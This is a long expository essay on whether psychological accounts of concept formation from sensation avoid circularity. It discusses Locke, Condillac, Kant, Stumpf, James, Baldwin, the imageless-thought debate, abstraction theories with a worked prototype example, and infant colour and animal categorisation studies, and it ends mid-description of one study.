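# Can psychology explain how concepts arise from sensation without assuming them at the start?

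## What the question asks, and how an explanation can assume what it should explain

Philosophy and psychology share the problem of how concepts originate. Adults sort what they meet into kinds, judging that this is red, that is a dog, or the noise came from the boiler. Newborn children presumably do very little of this, and their later ability to do it needs explaining. Since John Locke's *Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690), many philosophers and psychologists have looked for the explanation in sensation. They begin with a creature that only has sensations of warmth, colour or sound, add simple processes such as memory and association, and try to explain how it comes to think.

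Critics, from the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green to Wilfrid Sellars and Jerry Fodor in the twentieth century, raise the circularity objection that such histories already rely on the concept whose origin they claim to explain. A history may assume the concept in its process, its input or its starting state (everything the learner is assumed to have already, including innate capacities). The objection may hold against some proposed processes but not others, so each must be assessed separately.

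### Sensing red and thinking that something is red

When a baby looks at a ripe tomato, light reaches the retina and produces a state in the baby that a lime would not have produced. That state is a sensation of red, meaning a product of stimulation considered apart from any classification of the object.

Thinking that the tomato is red is different from sensing red. The thought groups the tomato with postboxes and blood and apart from limes, and it can be false. Either can also occur without the other. A cook can think that the tomatoes in a closed cupboard are red while seeing nothing red, and a driver deep in conversation can have red at the edge of her vision without thinking about it.

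Philosophers have disagreed about how wide the gap between sensation and concept is. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid sharply distinguished sensations, which he took to be states of feeling, from perceptions, which are acts of thinking something about an object. His French contemporary Étienne Bonnot de Condillac held that sensations represent things as much as any other thought does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac*. If Condillac was right, the gap is small, but partly because sensations already represent things, as concepts do.

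A concept is a mental capacity to think of things as being of a kind. One mark of a concept is that it can be used in new combinations. The British philosopher Gareth Evans called this the generality constraint: someone who can think that the tomato is red and that the ball is smooth must also be able to think that the ball is red and the tomato smooth. How far this ability must extend is debatable. *The generality of particular thought* presents objections to Evans's strong version and a new argument for a weaker one. Even on a weak version, a response that appears only with tomatoes is not yet a concept of red.

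Concepts also play a part in inference. Someone who thinks that a ball is red can conclude that it has a colour and that it is not green all over. A pigeon that pecks a key whenever a red light comes on responds to red, but it could do this without inferring anything, though pigeons may also be capable of inference.

A concept can also be misapplied. A white wall looks red under a red lamp, and a visitor who takes it to be red is wrong about the wall. Her sensation is not mistaken, because it is just the effect of that light on her eye. An account that ends with a creature reliably responding to red light has explained discrimination but not the concept of red.

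### Locke's programme and Condillac's statue

Locke turned the origin of ideas into a question of fact. According to Baldwin's *History of Psychology* (1913), earlier thinkers had appealed to divine illumination or innate ideas, while Locke looked to children, animals and what his age called primitive men. He held that simple ideas enter through the outer senses or through an inner sense that takes in the mind's own workings. He derived all other ideas from these, including general ideas, which he explained by abstraction. Although he denied innate ideas, his starting state still included innate powers, such as remembering and reflecting.

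In *Traité des sensations* (1754, reissued in 1984), Condillac tried to start from fewer assumptions. He imagined a statue organised internally like a human being, but with a mind that had never had an idea. Its marble exterior keeps every sense shut. The experimenter opens the senses one at a time, beginning with smell because it seems to contribute least to human knowledge, and asks at each stage what the statue could know.

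When someone holds a rose under the nose of Condillac's statue, onlookers see a statue smelling a rose. But Condillac wrote that, to itself, the statue is simply the smell of a rose, since it has no idea of a flower, a nose or anything outside itself. The smell takes up its whole capacity for feeling, which is all Condillac meant by attention. The smell is also pleasant or unpleasant, but the statue cannot yet want anything, because wanting requires an idea of another state it might be in.

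When the rose is taken away, the statue keeps an impression of its smell, and this memory is stronger or weaker depending on how much attention the smell received. If the statue is then given a carnation, its capacity to feel is divided between the carnation it smells and the rose it remembers. For Condillac, attending to two ideas at once is the same as comparing them. Comparison brings judgement with it, because the statue cannot attend to both smells without perceiving that one is not the other. Pleasure and pain drive this sequence, since a statue that feels worse than it remembers feeling has a reason to dwell on the better state.

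From there Condillac derived the statue's first general ideas. Some of its states please it and others do not, so it comes to separate contentment and discontent from the particular smells that caused them, and can then want pleasure in general. It forms the ideas of one, two and three by recalling distinct states. Beyond three, Condillac thought, it remembers only a vague multitude. But it does not acquire the concept of a violet. A hundred violets in succession put it into the same state a hundred times, and Condillac called this a particular idea because the statue does not know that there are violets that the idea could apply to in common.

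The statue takes longer to think of a thing as red. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, a statue with only sight would take itself to *be* red, just as it earlier took itself to be a smell. Touch changes this, because when the statue's hand presses its own chest, it feels solidity in both the hand and the chest. When its hand presses a stone, it feels solidity only in the hand, and judges that something else is there. It then moves its hands in front of its eyes, finds that colours come and go, and learns to place them on the things it can touch. It could not think that some thing is red until it had learned this.

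The weakest step comes much earlier, with memory. A lingering impression of the rose is a present state, and being faint would not make it past. Condillac first distinguished memory from sensation by its faintness, then conceded that a memory can be more vivid than a sensation. The only difference left is that the memory is of what the statue *was*, and there, in the encyclopedia's phrase, he "simply helped himself" to the notion of the past. Later in the same chapter he gave a different argument, that the statue is capable of memory because it has our organisation and we are capable of memory.

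Whether that is a fault depends on what Condillac meant to derive. On a strong reading, sensation produces every capacity of the mind, so he needed to explain the idea of the past, and he never did. On a weak reading, he could assume memory from the start, because sensation only teaches the use of capacities that are already there. Dunham (2019), in *Habits of Mind A Brand New Condillac*, also rejects the view that Condillac's mind is empty at birth, arguing that from 1754 onward Condillac held that it has an innate force, driven by needs, that directs how perception and thought develop.

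### Where a concept comes from and what entitles anyone to use it

On Baldwin's account, Locke wanted to show the validity of ideas, as well as their nature, by tracing how they originate and develop. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), separated the question of fact, how someone acquired a concept, from the question of right, what entitles anyone to apply it. Lawyers similarly distinguish possessing a field from holding title to it. Kant gave fate as an example of a concept widely used without a clear right to it. He called a history of how a concept was acquired an "empirical deduction", and he thought it futile for space, time and what he called the categories, such as cause and substance. In his view, the senses give the mind an occasion to form these concepts but do not supply their content.

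The German psychologist Carl Stumpf illustrated the distinction with the concept of red in a paper from the early 1890s (translated into English by Leech and Textor, 2020, in *Carl Stumpf, "Psychologie und Erkenntnistheorie"*). If a person gets the concept of red from perception, it does not follow that perception has to justify every judgement in which she uses it. The judgement "Red is not a figure" needs no observations beyond those that gave her the concept. And even if she has had all the concepts in a judgement from birth, experience may still be the only thing that entitles her to combine them in that way. For example, a person born with the concepts of raven and black would still have to look at some ravens to be entitled to judge that ravens are black.

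An answer about entitlement also doesn't settle the question of origin. A proof that geometry holds of everything in space would leave open whether infants see depth at birth or learn to see it. Some of Kant's followers concluded that they could ignore psychology. Stumpf thought that Kant himself could not, because he had claimed that the idea of space resists analysis and does not come through the senses. Those are claims about the mind, and psychologists might find them false. Stumpf complained that philosophers had separated the sciences and conflated the questions, when they should have connected the sciences and kept the questions distinct.

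The circularity objection applies to the question of origin. A history of how children come to think of things as red may avoid circularity without giving anyone a reason to believe that this tomato is red. This is not a defect, because the history was not meant to answer the question of right.

### Three places where the concept can slip in

In a simple story, a child has sensations of red from a tomato, a postbox and her favourite cup, and she notices what the three have in common. Her father says "red" each time, and she attaches the word to the common feature. A critic can object to the description of her early state, to the process or to the input, but these objections are not equally good.

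The story uses the word "red" to describe the child's sensation before the child has the concept. By itself this is harmless. A geologist who writes that a sandstone formed in the Permian period uses concepts without attributing them to the sandstone. Stumpf made a similar point about thinking. A theorist needs the concept of necessity to sort judgements into necessary and non-necessary ones, but a person can know that an apple is an apple without it. Similarly, "a sensation of red" can mean the state that ripe tomatoes normally produce in human beings, and in that sense the phrase attributes no opinion to the child. The problem arises when the storyteller moves from "she has a sensation of red" to "she is aware of it as red" and makes the next step depend on that awareness. William James called this confusion of standpoints the psychologist's fallacy. Condillac tried to guard against it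 by asking his readers to put themselves exactly in the statue's place, with only its senses and ideas.

**The process.** The child "notices what the three have in common". But all three are also solid, shiny and smaller than a house, and her father has pointed at each of them. To notice that they are all red, she has to take each of them to be red, and that capacity is what needs explaining. The objection is a good one here. A defender can replace noticing with a simpler process, in which the child's visual system responds in nearly the same way to all three and a habit she forms with one carries over to the others. This removes the circularity, but it adds a built-in response to similarity to the starting state, and the defender still has to show that a habit which carries over amounts to a concept.

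Stumpf found a circle of the same kind in the psychology of his day. Some theorists held that sensations arrive without any order of place or strength, and that the mind arranges them with the help of accompanying signs. Stumpf replied that signs can guide the arrangement only if they already form a series and the mind can recognise where each one belongs in it. Ordering the signs would then require further signs, and so on without end. He concluded that the order must come with the sensations themselves.

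An explanation can assume the concept in the input the child receives. Her father says "red" at the tomato and not at the lime. He picked the examples, probably left out the doubtful ones, and corrects her when she calls an orange red, so someone who already has the concept has sorted her evidence. The story can still explain how this child learns, because her father's competence is a fact about her surroundings and she still has to do something with what he gives her. But it can't explain how colour concepts arose in the first place, or prove that sensation is enough, because it requires a teacher who already has the concept, and that teacher would have needed a teacher too.

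### What a non-circular account has to show

An account of how a concept arises has to state what the learner can do at the start, what reaches the learner and who arranged it, and what happens at each step. None of these can include the ability to think of things as being of the kind the concept picks out. One practical check is to replace every use of the concept in the steps with a description of what the learner can do at that moment. For example, "notices that they are red" becomes "responds to them alike". If the next step no longer follows, the account has assumed the concept it was meant to explain; otherwise, the concept was only part of the theorist's description.

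An explanation also has to produce an actual concept, since the easiest way to avoid circularity is to explain something simpler. A child who says "red" in front of tomatoes has learned only a label if she cannot think that a car she has never seen is red and draws no conclusion from the word. Condillac's statue does more than this. It applies the idea of contentment to many different smells, and Condillac allowed that it can make mistakes. Having often changed from one smell to another, it judges that it can change again, and that judgement would be false if an experimenter held the same flower under its nose for ever.

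The starting state need not be poor. A theorist may say that memory, a response to similar colours, or even the concept of cause is innate. This is nativism about those items, and it is not circular, because the theorist does not claim to derive what she assumes. Other concepts may also help in learning a new one. If a child uses the concepts *same* and *thing* to learn *red*, the account of *red* can still hold, but *same* and *thing* then need their own explanation. The difficulty grows as the concepts become more general, because eventually every proposed process seems to use them. For example, the statue's first judgement, that the carnation is not the rose, already requires a grasp of difference.

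## Observing mental states and describing earlier ones in later terms

Any account of how concepts arise has to describe the mental states that came before them. Newborns cannot report their mental states, and adults do not remember having them. Locke and his successors relied mainly on introspection, which means observing and reporting one's own mental states. They looked for the simplest states in themselves and supposed that a mind begins with such states. A theorist who does this may misreport his own states or describe an infant's in terms that fit only his own.

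### How a feeling becomes a report

Suppose a man waiting for a late train feels irritated. A moment later he remembers the feeling, calls it anger and groups it with other times he felt angry. His memory may have lost part of the feeling or filled in a gap, and the word "anger" may fit only roughly. He also needs a concept of anger to group the feeling this way, though he did not need one to feel irritated. His report can therefore contain a concept that was not part of the feeling.

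The French philosopher Auguste Comte denied that anyone could observe his own thinking. He argued that thinking and observing use the same bodily organ, so a thinker cannot divide himself in two, with one half reasoning while the other watches. Comte allowed that people might observe their own passions, because he believed that passion and observation have separate organs, but he thought that a strong passion prevents observation. He also found self-observation absurd in practice, because philosophers advised the observer to shut out sensations and stop all intellectual work, and then to watch his mind at work when it was no longer doing anything.

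John Stuart Mill replied that we can study a thought through memory the moment after it occurs, while the impression is still fresh. He added that we plainly do know our own reasoning, and not merely by its results, the way a sleepwalker might learn what he had done. James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), agreed with Mill about how psychologists get their knowledge, and with Comte that a feeling must be over before anyone can name it. Someone who says "I feel tired" is at that moment in a state of saying that he is tired. James thought that any tiredness in this state differs considerably from the tiredness felt just before, because naming it has briefly weakened it. He conceded in a footnote that such quick reports are probably accurate, because the tiredness outlasts the remark.

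Others, including the philosopher Franz Brentano, held that people cannot be wrong about a present mental state, because it is exactly as it appears. James answered that if having mental states were enough, babies would be psychologists, and infallible ones. A psychologist also has to name, classify and compare states, and people make mistakes when they name and classify anything. James doubted that anyone can be sure whether an object feels larger against the back or the cheek, in what order several rapid feelings came, or how much of seeing a chair comes from the eye and how much from previous knowledge. If nobody can tell what the eye contributes, then introspection does not reliably show where sensation ends and concepts begin. James concluded that introspection is difficult and fallible in the same way as all observation, and that the only safeguard is to check each report against whatever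 else psychologists find out.

A 1910 experiment by Cheves Perky shows how badly people can classify their own mental states. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she asked people to imagine an object, such as a banana, while a faint picture of it appeared on a screen without their knowledge. They failed to detect the picture, which suggests that they mistook something they saw for something they imagined.

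Even an observer who notices everything may have trouble naming it. James complained that everyday language has few words for mental states and that people describe many sensations by their usual objects, as in "an odour of violets". People easily overlook what has no name. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Presuppositions and Background Assumptions*, discuss the philosopher Christopher Hill's more general claim that anyone who describes an introspected state inevitably uses concepts tied to some theory. If Hill is right, careful training can improve the concepts observers use but cannot enable them to describe a state without concepts.

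### Two forms of the psychologist's fallacy

Even with an accurate report, a psychologist can commit what James called the psychologist's fallacy. He knows the mental state he describes, the object it is about and much else, while the person or animal in that state may know only a little about the object.

In one form of the fallacy, the psychologist supposes that a thought knows its object in the way that he knows it. This mistake is easy to make because he can usually name a thought only by its object. When a boiler bangs and a cat looks up, he says that the cat hears the boiler. This is true, since the boiler made the noise, but it does not follow that the cat takes the noise to come from a boiler, or from any kind of thing. James traced a related error to the same habit of speech. Theorists assume that the thought of a dog and a cat must consist of two smaller thoughts because it is about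 two animals. He accused the whole English tradition from Locke and Hume of building the mind out of separate "ideas" in this way.

In the fallacy's other form, the psychologist knows what caused a mental state, what came before it and which other states it resembles, and he assumes that whoever is in the state is aware of all this too. Condillac did this in his account of memory. He knew that the statue's faint smell of rose was left over from an earlier one, and he wrote as if the statue knew it too, although only an outside observer could yet notice how the two states were related.

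In both forms, the inference is faulty, but the conclusion may still be true. The caretaker who looks up when the boiler bangs probably does think of the noise as the boiler. But a psychologist who credits him with that thought needs evidence about the caretaker, such as what he says or does next. The psychologist's own knowledge that the noise came from a boiler is not evidence of what the caretaker thought.

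With infants and animals such evidence is much harder to get. James called the interpretation of their mental states "wild work", because so little restrains the investigator's own outlook. He gave examples of observers who see too little, such as an adult who decides that a child has no self-consciousness because the child speaks of himself in the third person, or a traveller who decides that a people has no moral feeling because their actions shock him. So a theorist can't avoid error by always choosing the description that attributes less to the mind. James advised investigators to use such observations to test a definite hypothesis and to be as candid as possible. Psychologists still argue about what an infant understands when it looks longer at one event than at another.

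### Baldwin's rules for explaining development

James Mark Baldwin, an American psychologist and historian of psychology, tried to turn such warnings into rules. In *Thought and Things* (1906), he asked how thinking develops from simpler forms of knowing and set out what he called the axioms, postulates and canons of "genetic" science, meaning the science of development.

He wrote "A becomes B" with a double bracket instead of an equals sign, which would suggest that A and B are identical or equal in quantity. An equation also works in both directions, which development does not. From this he drew the rule that nobody can fully explain a developmental series by reading it backwards. For example, an adult's judgement that something is a dog has a subject and a predicate. A theorist who reads backwards starts with that structure and looks for a small or hidden version of it in a baby who turns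 towards a barking noise.

When the theorist finds nothing there, he may say that the judgement is "implicit" or "potential" in the baby's response. Baldwin thought these words hid the lack of an explanation. His rule was that a theorist may attribute to a mental stage only what is actually present at that stage, and he accused theorists of breaking it when they found a "potential" self in experience that did not yet include a self. He compared this to saying that the tree is implicit in the seed. One can say so, but a biologist wants to know the actual series of changes by which the seed grows into a tree.

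Talk of potential can be harmless. Sugar is soluble even when it is dry, because of how its molecules are arranged now. Similarly, someone who says that an infant potentially has the concept of number may mean that the infant has a mechanism that responds to quantity and will change with practice in counting. That is a testable claim about the starting state. But once the theorist has described the mechanism, the word "potential" adds nothing to the explanation.

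Baldwin also warned against the opposite mistake of defining the later capacity so loosely that it appears everywhere. He raised both dangers in discussing the British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet, who had looked for a definition of judgement that would cover all its forms. If judging means no more than responding differently to different things, then a newborn judges, and so does a pigeon trained to peck at a red light. The theorist has then changed the meaning of "judgement" instead of explaining how it arose. Baldwin recommended starting from a clear case of the capacity and looking for the conditions that led to it. The same applies to concepts, because if every reliable response counted as one, no account of their origin could fail.

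Baldwin also insisted that all mental development is continuous, so these rules do not mean that a later capacity appears from nowhere. He thought it grows out of earlier capacities without having been among them. This is not mysterious in itself, since a beard grows gradually on a chin that once had none.

He also made a stronger claim, that no one can construct a truly developmental series before it has happened. He offered this as a postulate of method, but a non-circular account of concepts does not need it. If a theorist described a child's starting state and correctly predicted what the child would learn next, that would be a success for her theory. The rule worth keeping is the weaker one, that a capacity's presence at a later stage is not evidence that it was present earlier.

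### The dispute over imageless thought

In the first decade of the twentieth century, psychologists tried to discover by experiment what adult thinking consists of. Some held that it consists of sensations and mental images, such as a remembered colour or the imagined sound of a word. If so, a theorist who begins with sensation already has all the materials of thought. Others thought that some thinking involves no images, which would leave such a theorist with more to explain.

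Much of the evidence for imageless thought came from a group at the University of Würzburg led by Oswald Külpe. Edward Titchener, their chief opponent in America, described their methods in *Lectures on the Experimental Psychology of the Thought-Processes* (1909). He reported that Karl Marbe gave his observers simple tasks, such as comparing two weights, singing the note of a tuning-fork or adding two numbers, and then asked for a full description of what they had experienced. Henry Watt showed his observers a printed noun and told them to reply with a word related to it in a specified way, such as the word for a part of the thing it named. In some series he had them concentrate on a single stage of the task, such as the search for a word.

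Narziss Ach based an experimental procedure on Mill's answer to Comte. After each trial, he gave his observers several minutes to examine the experience while it still lingered, and he questioned them as they did so.

Karl Bühler gave his observers harder material. He read out an aphorism or a question, timed their yes or no answer, and then had them describe what had gone through their minds. One observer took six seconds to answer yes when asked whether our thought can apprehend the nature of thought. He reported that he had at first suspected a trick and had then suddenly thought of Hegel's objection to Kant. He said he knew exactly what the objection was, but the thought contained no words or images, and the name "Hegel" came to him only afterwards. In the United States, Robert Woodworth collected similar reports. When he asked someone to name substances more costly than gold, the person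 said that the thought of diamonds came before the sound of the word, and without any picture.

Titchener had a very different mind, and he described it to his audience so that they could allow for his bias. When he thought about the progress of science, he tended to see the tide coming in over a rocky shore. When he read that someone was stately, he saw a hand holding up a grey skirt. Thomas (2014), in *Supplement to Mental Imagery*, reports that Titchener even had an image for the concept of meaning, the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark and plastic. Titchener insisted that such a picture *was* his understanding of a matter and did not just accompany it. When his trained observers at Cornell examined the kind of thoughts that the Würzburg psychologists had called imageless, they reported images and faint bodily sensations.

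*Imageless Thought* (The Brains Blog, 2006) gives the standard account, in which a long, inconclusive squabble followed, with the two camps getting different results from introspection. Each side could explain away the other's results, since an observer who reported no image might have missed a faint one, and one who reported an image might have produced it by looking for it.

In *Theories of Knowledge*, the philosopher Leslie Walker described a case of the second kind. He imagined calling on a friend and hearing that the friend had already gone to his office. Walker would understand this at once without picturing an office or his friend in the street. But when he dwelt on the phrase "going to an office", he saw people hurrying to catch trains, and clerks on high stools with pens behind their ears. He concluded that none of these images was essential to its meaning, since people can go to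 offices in many other ways. Someone asked to examine the thought more closely could easily have reported the clerks as part of it.

The choice of observers made matters worse. Bühler had seven but relied entirely on the two most experienced, one of whom was Külpe himself. Woodworth sometimes interrupted with questions such as "Any visual picture?", which might prompt an observer to find one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gestalt psychologists studying perception later preferred observers who knew nothing of the experimenter's theories, and asked them for immediate descriptions of how things looked.

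Even perfect agreement about the images would have left the main question open. Titchener said that his picture of the tide was no more definite when it recalled an afternoon's walk than when it meant the progress of science, so the picture itself need not differ between the two thoughts. According to Thomas, Titchener believed that an image carries meaning mainly because of its place in a network of associated images. But an observer can't discover that network by inspecting one image at one moment, because the network concerns what would come to mind next. An opponent could reply that the concept is what determines which images come next.

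Each side may also have described its own observers' thinking correctly. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton had found people, including leading scientists, who could not form mental images. Titchener himself thought that frankly accepting such differences would do much to calm the controversy. But if people differ in this way, neither side could generalise from its own observers to all thinking.

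*A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy* argues that the observers did in fact agree about imageless thought, in which case they probably quarrelled over how to classify what they had all noticed. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has since tried to reduce the role of memory. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, describes training people to report only what they were experiencing at the moment a beeper sounded. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, describe thoughts experienced without words or images, which look much like those Bühler's observers reported. The beep shortens the delay between the experience and the start of the report, but Hurlburt's subjects could take half an hour to describe one second of experience, and they were naming and classifying throughout.

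### What adults can tell about the order of development

Settling whether people can think without images would not have shown how concepts arise. Even if adults often think without images, they may have needed them as children to learn the words, just as a typist who no longer looks at the keys once had to. And even if Titchener was right that images run through all adult thought, the images could have gathered around concepts that people already had. His picture of the tide, for example, presumably came to stand for scientific progress after he had some idea of what science was.

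Introspection helps show what a theory of the origin of concepts has to explain. If Walker understood, without picturing anything, that his friend had gone to the office, a theory that explains only how people come to have mental pictures of offices is incomplete. His report, though fallible, is evidence about a concept he already uses, not about how he acquired it.

An adult also cannot work out the order of development by analysing his experience into simple parts. A piano tuner can learn to hear separate overtones in a single note. Each overtone is simpler than the note, but he had heard such notes for years before he could pick the overtones out. Walker similarly argued that when psychologists analyse seeing a picture on a wall into many sensations, including those from the movement and focusing of the eyes, they list things the person was quite unconscious of when he saw it. Such sensations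 may well have been a baby's first experiences, but an adult's ability to isolate them does not prove this.

Adults remember learning some concepts, such as that of an overtone, but they already had many others by then, so these memories reveal little about how the first concepts arose. People can also be wrong about recent changes in their own minds. Hurlburt describes a 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Comparison with a control group showed that doing so had changed their attitudes, but none of them noticed.

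In another 1970 experiment, Michael Storms and Richard Nisbett gave insomniacs dummy pills that they said would cause a rapid heartbeat and other symptoms of insomnia. The insomniacs reported falling asleep sooner on nights they took the pills, but none of them thought the pills were the reason. From these and many other studies, Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded in 1977 that people may have little ability to report accurately on their mental processes. Hurlburt objects that this conclusion is too broad, because the studies did not ask people what they were experiencing at a particular moment. Even if reports of momentary experience are accurate, a theory of how concepts arise is about causes and changes over time, which the people in these experiments failed to report correctly.

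Baldwin compared the study of a mental state at one moment to a cross-section, and the study of its development to a section cut lengthwise. Adult introspection provides only the cross-section. He held that a theorist can establish how one stage passes into the next only by observing the series of stages itself or by interpreting a parallel series. For concepts, that means observing children as they acquire them, though an adult must still interpret what the children do.

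## Abstracting a concept from similar sensations

According to Locke's *Essay*, a child's first ideas are of particular people, such as her nurse and her mother, and the names she gives them apply only to those people. Later she notices that many other things resemble them in shape and in other ways. She then forms a general idea by keeping what they all share and leaving out what is peculiar to each, and she names it "man". She can form the idea of an animal in the same way, by dropping the human shape and keeping life, sensation and movement.

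Abstraction means forming a general concept by attending to what several experienced things share and ignoring the rest. Locke thought people get the idea of whiteness this way. Someone sees the same colour in chalk or snow today that he saw in milk yesterday. He considers that colour apart from its time and place and from everything that came with it, such as the coldness of the snow. He then lets it stand for all colours of that kind and names it.

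Scholars disagree about what Locke thought abstraction produces. According to Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, some take him to mean that the person keeps the full idea of the snow and attends to only part of it. Others think the person makes a new idea that leaves out the unwanted parts. Locke thought introspection was all the proof anyone needed that this procedure occurs, but George Berkeley and David Hume denied finding it in their own minds.

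### The general triangle

The Irish philosopher Berkeley argued against abstract ideas in his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). Locke had described a general idea of a triangle that is equilateral, isosceles and scalene all at once, and also none of these. Berkeley asked his readers to try to form such an idea. No one can picture a triangle without giving its sides definite proportions.

This is a good objection to general pictures, but Laurence and Margolis point out that a defender of abstraction can deny that ideas are pictures, or that an idea can represent only what it resembles. The word "triangle" has no sides, yet it applies to every triangle. *Locke and Reid on Abstraction* (1986) describes a reading of Locke that avoids Berkeley's criticism and brings the two philosophers' views close together.

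Berkeley held that a particular idea becomes general through the way people use it. When a geometer proves something about a line an inch long, the proof holds for all lines because no step depends on its length. In a later edition Berkeley conceded that someone can consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles. So his account also relies on people attending to one aspect of a thing and ignoring the others, but he didn't explain how they do it.

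In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume followed Berkeley in rejecting both the process of abstraction and the abstract ideas it was supposed to produce (Pappas, 1989, *Abstract General Ideas in Hume*). He explained general ideas by habit instead. Someone who has found a resemblance among several triangles calls them all by one name. When he later hears the name, he pictures a single triangle, perhaps an equilateral one, but his idea is general because he is also ready to picture others. If somebody tells him that the three angles of a triangle are always equal, scalene triangles come to mind and he sees that this is false.

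In *Hume and cognitive science*, Collier (2005) considers this theory plausible and says a version of it still has defenders. According to modern exemplar theories, people similarly remember individual examples of a kind and compare new things with them. But Hume started with a person who has already found a resemblance, and Laurence and Margolis object that he never asked how the person registers it.

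### Choosing the respect in which things are alike

Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, so the child with the tomato, the postbox and the cup had to pick out their colour. The German philosopher Ernst Cassirer based an objection on this in *Substance and Function* (1910). If comparing things and keeping what they share were enough to form a concept, grouping cherries and raw meat as red, juicy, edible things would form one. Cassirer took this example from Hermann Lotze, and both considered such a grouping worthless as a concept. Cassirer concluded that things count as alike only from some point of view, which is not itself another feature they share. Someone who gets *white* from chalk, snow and milk must already be comparing their colours.

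Laurence and Margolis sharpen the objection by asking how a child represents a snowball before she has the concept *white*. If she represents it as cold, round and white, she already has the general representation that abstraction was supposed to give her. If she represents one snowball only as *this* and another only as *that*, she has no reason to group them.

Thomas Reid held that the whiteness of one sheet of paper is a different thing from the whiteness of the next, so perhaps a child can notice each whiteness without already having a general idea. But she would also have to notice that the two are similar. If that similarity belongs only to this pair, then a third white thing adds two more similarities. The child must then recognise that the three similarities are alike, and so on without end.

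Alternatively, the child might represent the whole snowball by a single state that has no parts. Laurence and Margolis reply that she would then need a separate state for every combination of features. A hundred features that a thing can have or lack give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than 10³⁰. It would also be unclear how she gets from such a state to whiteness alone. They conclude that some general representations must be innate, though they offer this as the best explanation, not a proof.

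The French psychologist Théodule Ribot thought that interest determines which feature we pick out. In *The Evolution of General Ideas* (translated in 1899), he observed that a jockey, a vet and a painter notice different qualities in the same horse. He argued that need and usefulness also direct attention in animals and infants, long before speech. This would explain why a hungry monkey picks out the colour of ripe fruit, and it might even make Lotze's group of red, juicy, edible things useful to the monkey.

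The vet's attention depends on concepts he already has, so his case doesn't explain how concepts arise. The monkey's case is better, but hunger can strengthen its response to colour only if that response is already separate from its response to shape. Ribot assumed this separation at the start when he wrote an experience as *a* + *b* + *c*, with attention strengthening *a*.

### Responding to similarity without thinking about it

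The best reply to Cassirer, suggested earlier, is that a creature can respond to similarity without thinking of the respect in which things are similar. A pigeon trained to peck at a red light will peck at an orange light more readily than at a green one, and this requires only that red and orange produce similar states in the pigeon. Hume came close to this idea in a note to the *Treatise*, where he said that blue is more like green than like scarlet, although all three are simple ideas. If simple ideas have no parts, the similarity between blue and green can't come from a shared part.

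In 1969, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine based an account of word learning on innate responses to similarity. He assumed that, from birth, children can distinguish fine shades of colour and respond to some shades as closer together than others. When a child calls things "white", other people's reactions teach her which neighbouring shades the word covers. Laurence and Margolis adopt this approach but object that Quine explained similarity only as a tendency to respond alike, which restates what he had to explain. They ask for a mechanism that would explain the tendency.

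A little arithmetic can supply a simple one. Suppose that each thing a learner meets puts it into a state that a theorist can describe by a list of numbers, one for each feature to which the learner's senses respond. After *n* examples, the learner stores their average, which psychologists call a prototype:

*p* = (*x*¹ + *x*² + … + *x*ⁿ) / *n*

Here the raised numbers only label the examples. When the learner meets a new thing *y*, its response depends on the distance between *y* and the prototype. For two features, this distance is

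*d* = *w*₁|*y*₁ − *p*₁| + *w*₂|*y*₂ − *p*₂|

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ determine how much a difference in each feature counts. If the distance is below a fixed cutoff, the learner responds to the new thing as it does to the examples.

Take redness and roundness, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A child meets a tomato (9, 8), a cherry (8, 10) and a red ball (10, 9), so her prototype is (9, 9). She then meets a postbox (9, 4) and a lime (3, 9). With a cutoff of 3, what she does with them depends on the weights:

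| Weight of redness | Weight of roundness | Distance of postbox | Distance of lime | Grouped with the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | Neither |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 6 | Postbox |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 1.2 | Lime |

The same three examples and the same average can therefore yield a category of round red things, red things or round things, depending on the weights. The procedure is not circular, because only the theorist uses the concept of red. But Cassirer was right that the examples alone don't determine the category. The weights play the role of his "point of view", and the theorist has put them into the starting state.

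A learner might also adjust its weights through experience, for example by giving less weight to features that vary more among the examples. This is a mechanical version of Locke's advice to drop what differs. Redness and roundness vary equally among the tomato, cherry and ball, so this rule would leave their weights equal. With the postbox included, roundness deviates from its mean by 1.875 on average, and redness by only 0.5. If each weight is inversely proportional to this variation, roundness counts about a quarter as much as redness, and the child has moved towards a category of red things. Cameron Buckner has argued that deep neural networks perform a more powerful kind of abstraction.

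But the postbox first has to be counted among the examples, and with equal weights the child would have left it out. Her father can include it by saying "red", but then the input includes his concept. Even with his help, the child starts with a set of features and a rule for changing their weights. A creature whose eyes did not respond to differences of hue could not acquire the concept of redness by changing weights.

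Experiments can test how much of this structure human infants start with. Laurence and Margolis describe a 1976 study in which Bornstein, Kessen and Weiskopf showed four-month-olds a blue light of 480 nanometres until they began to lose interest. The infants then saw a new blue of 450 nanometres and a green of 510. Both differed from the first light by 30 nanometres, but the infants looked significantly longer only at the green. Franklin and Davies repeated the finding in 2004 with a stricter measure of the distance between colours. So infants seem to have some colour boundaries by four months, though by then they have had four months of seeing colours.

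These boundaries do not determine which colour concepts people end up with. The Berinmo of Papua New Guinea have one word that covers yellow and many shades that English speakers call green. Yet Regier, Kay and Cook compared colour words in 110 languages from nonindustrialised societies and found that the best examples of those words tended to cluster around the best examples of six English colour words. A learner might begin with an innate similarity space that has some boundaries or central colours, and adjust it as she learns to talk.

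### Cats and dogs at three months

Animals vary in many more ways than coloured lights. In *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993) tested whether infants of three and four months would group photographs of animals. Each infant saw twelve different cats or twelve different dogs, two at a time, in six 15-second trials. In two more trials of 10 seconds each, a new animal of the same kind appeared beside an animal of another kind. Infants tend to look longer at what is new, so those who had grouped the cats should find a new cat familiar and look more at the other animal.

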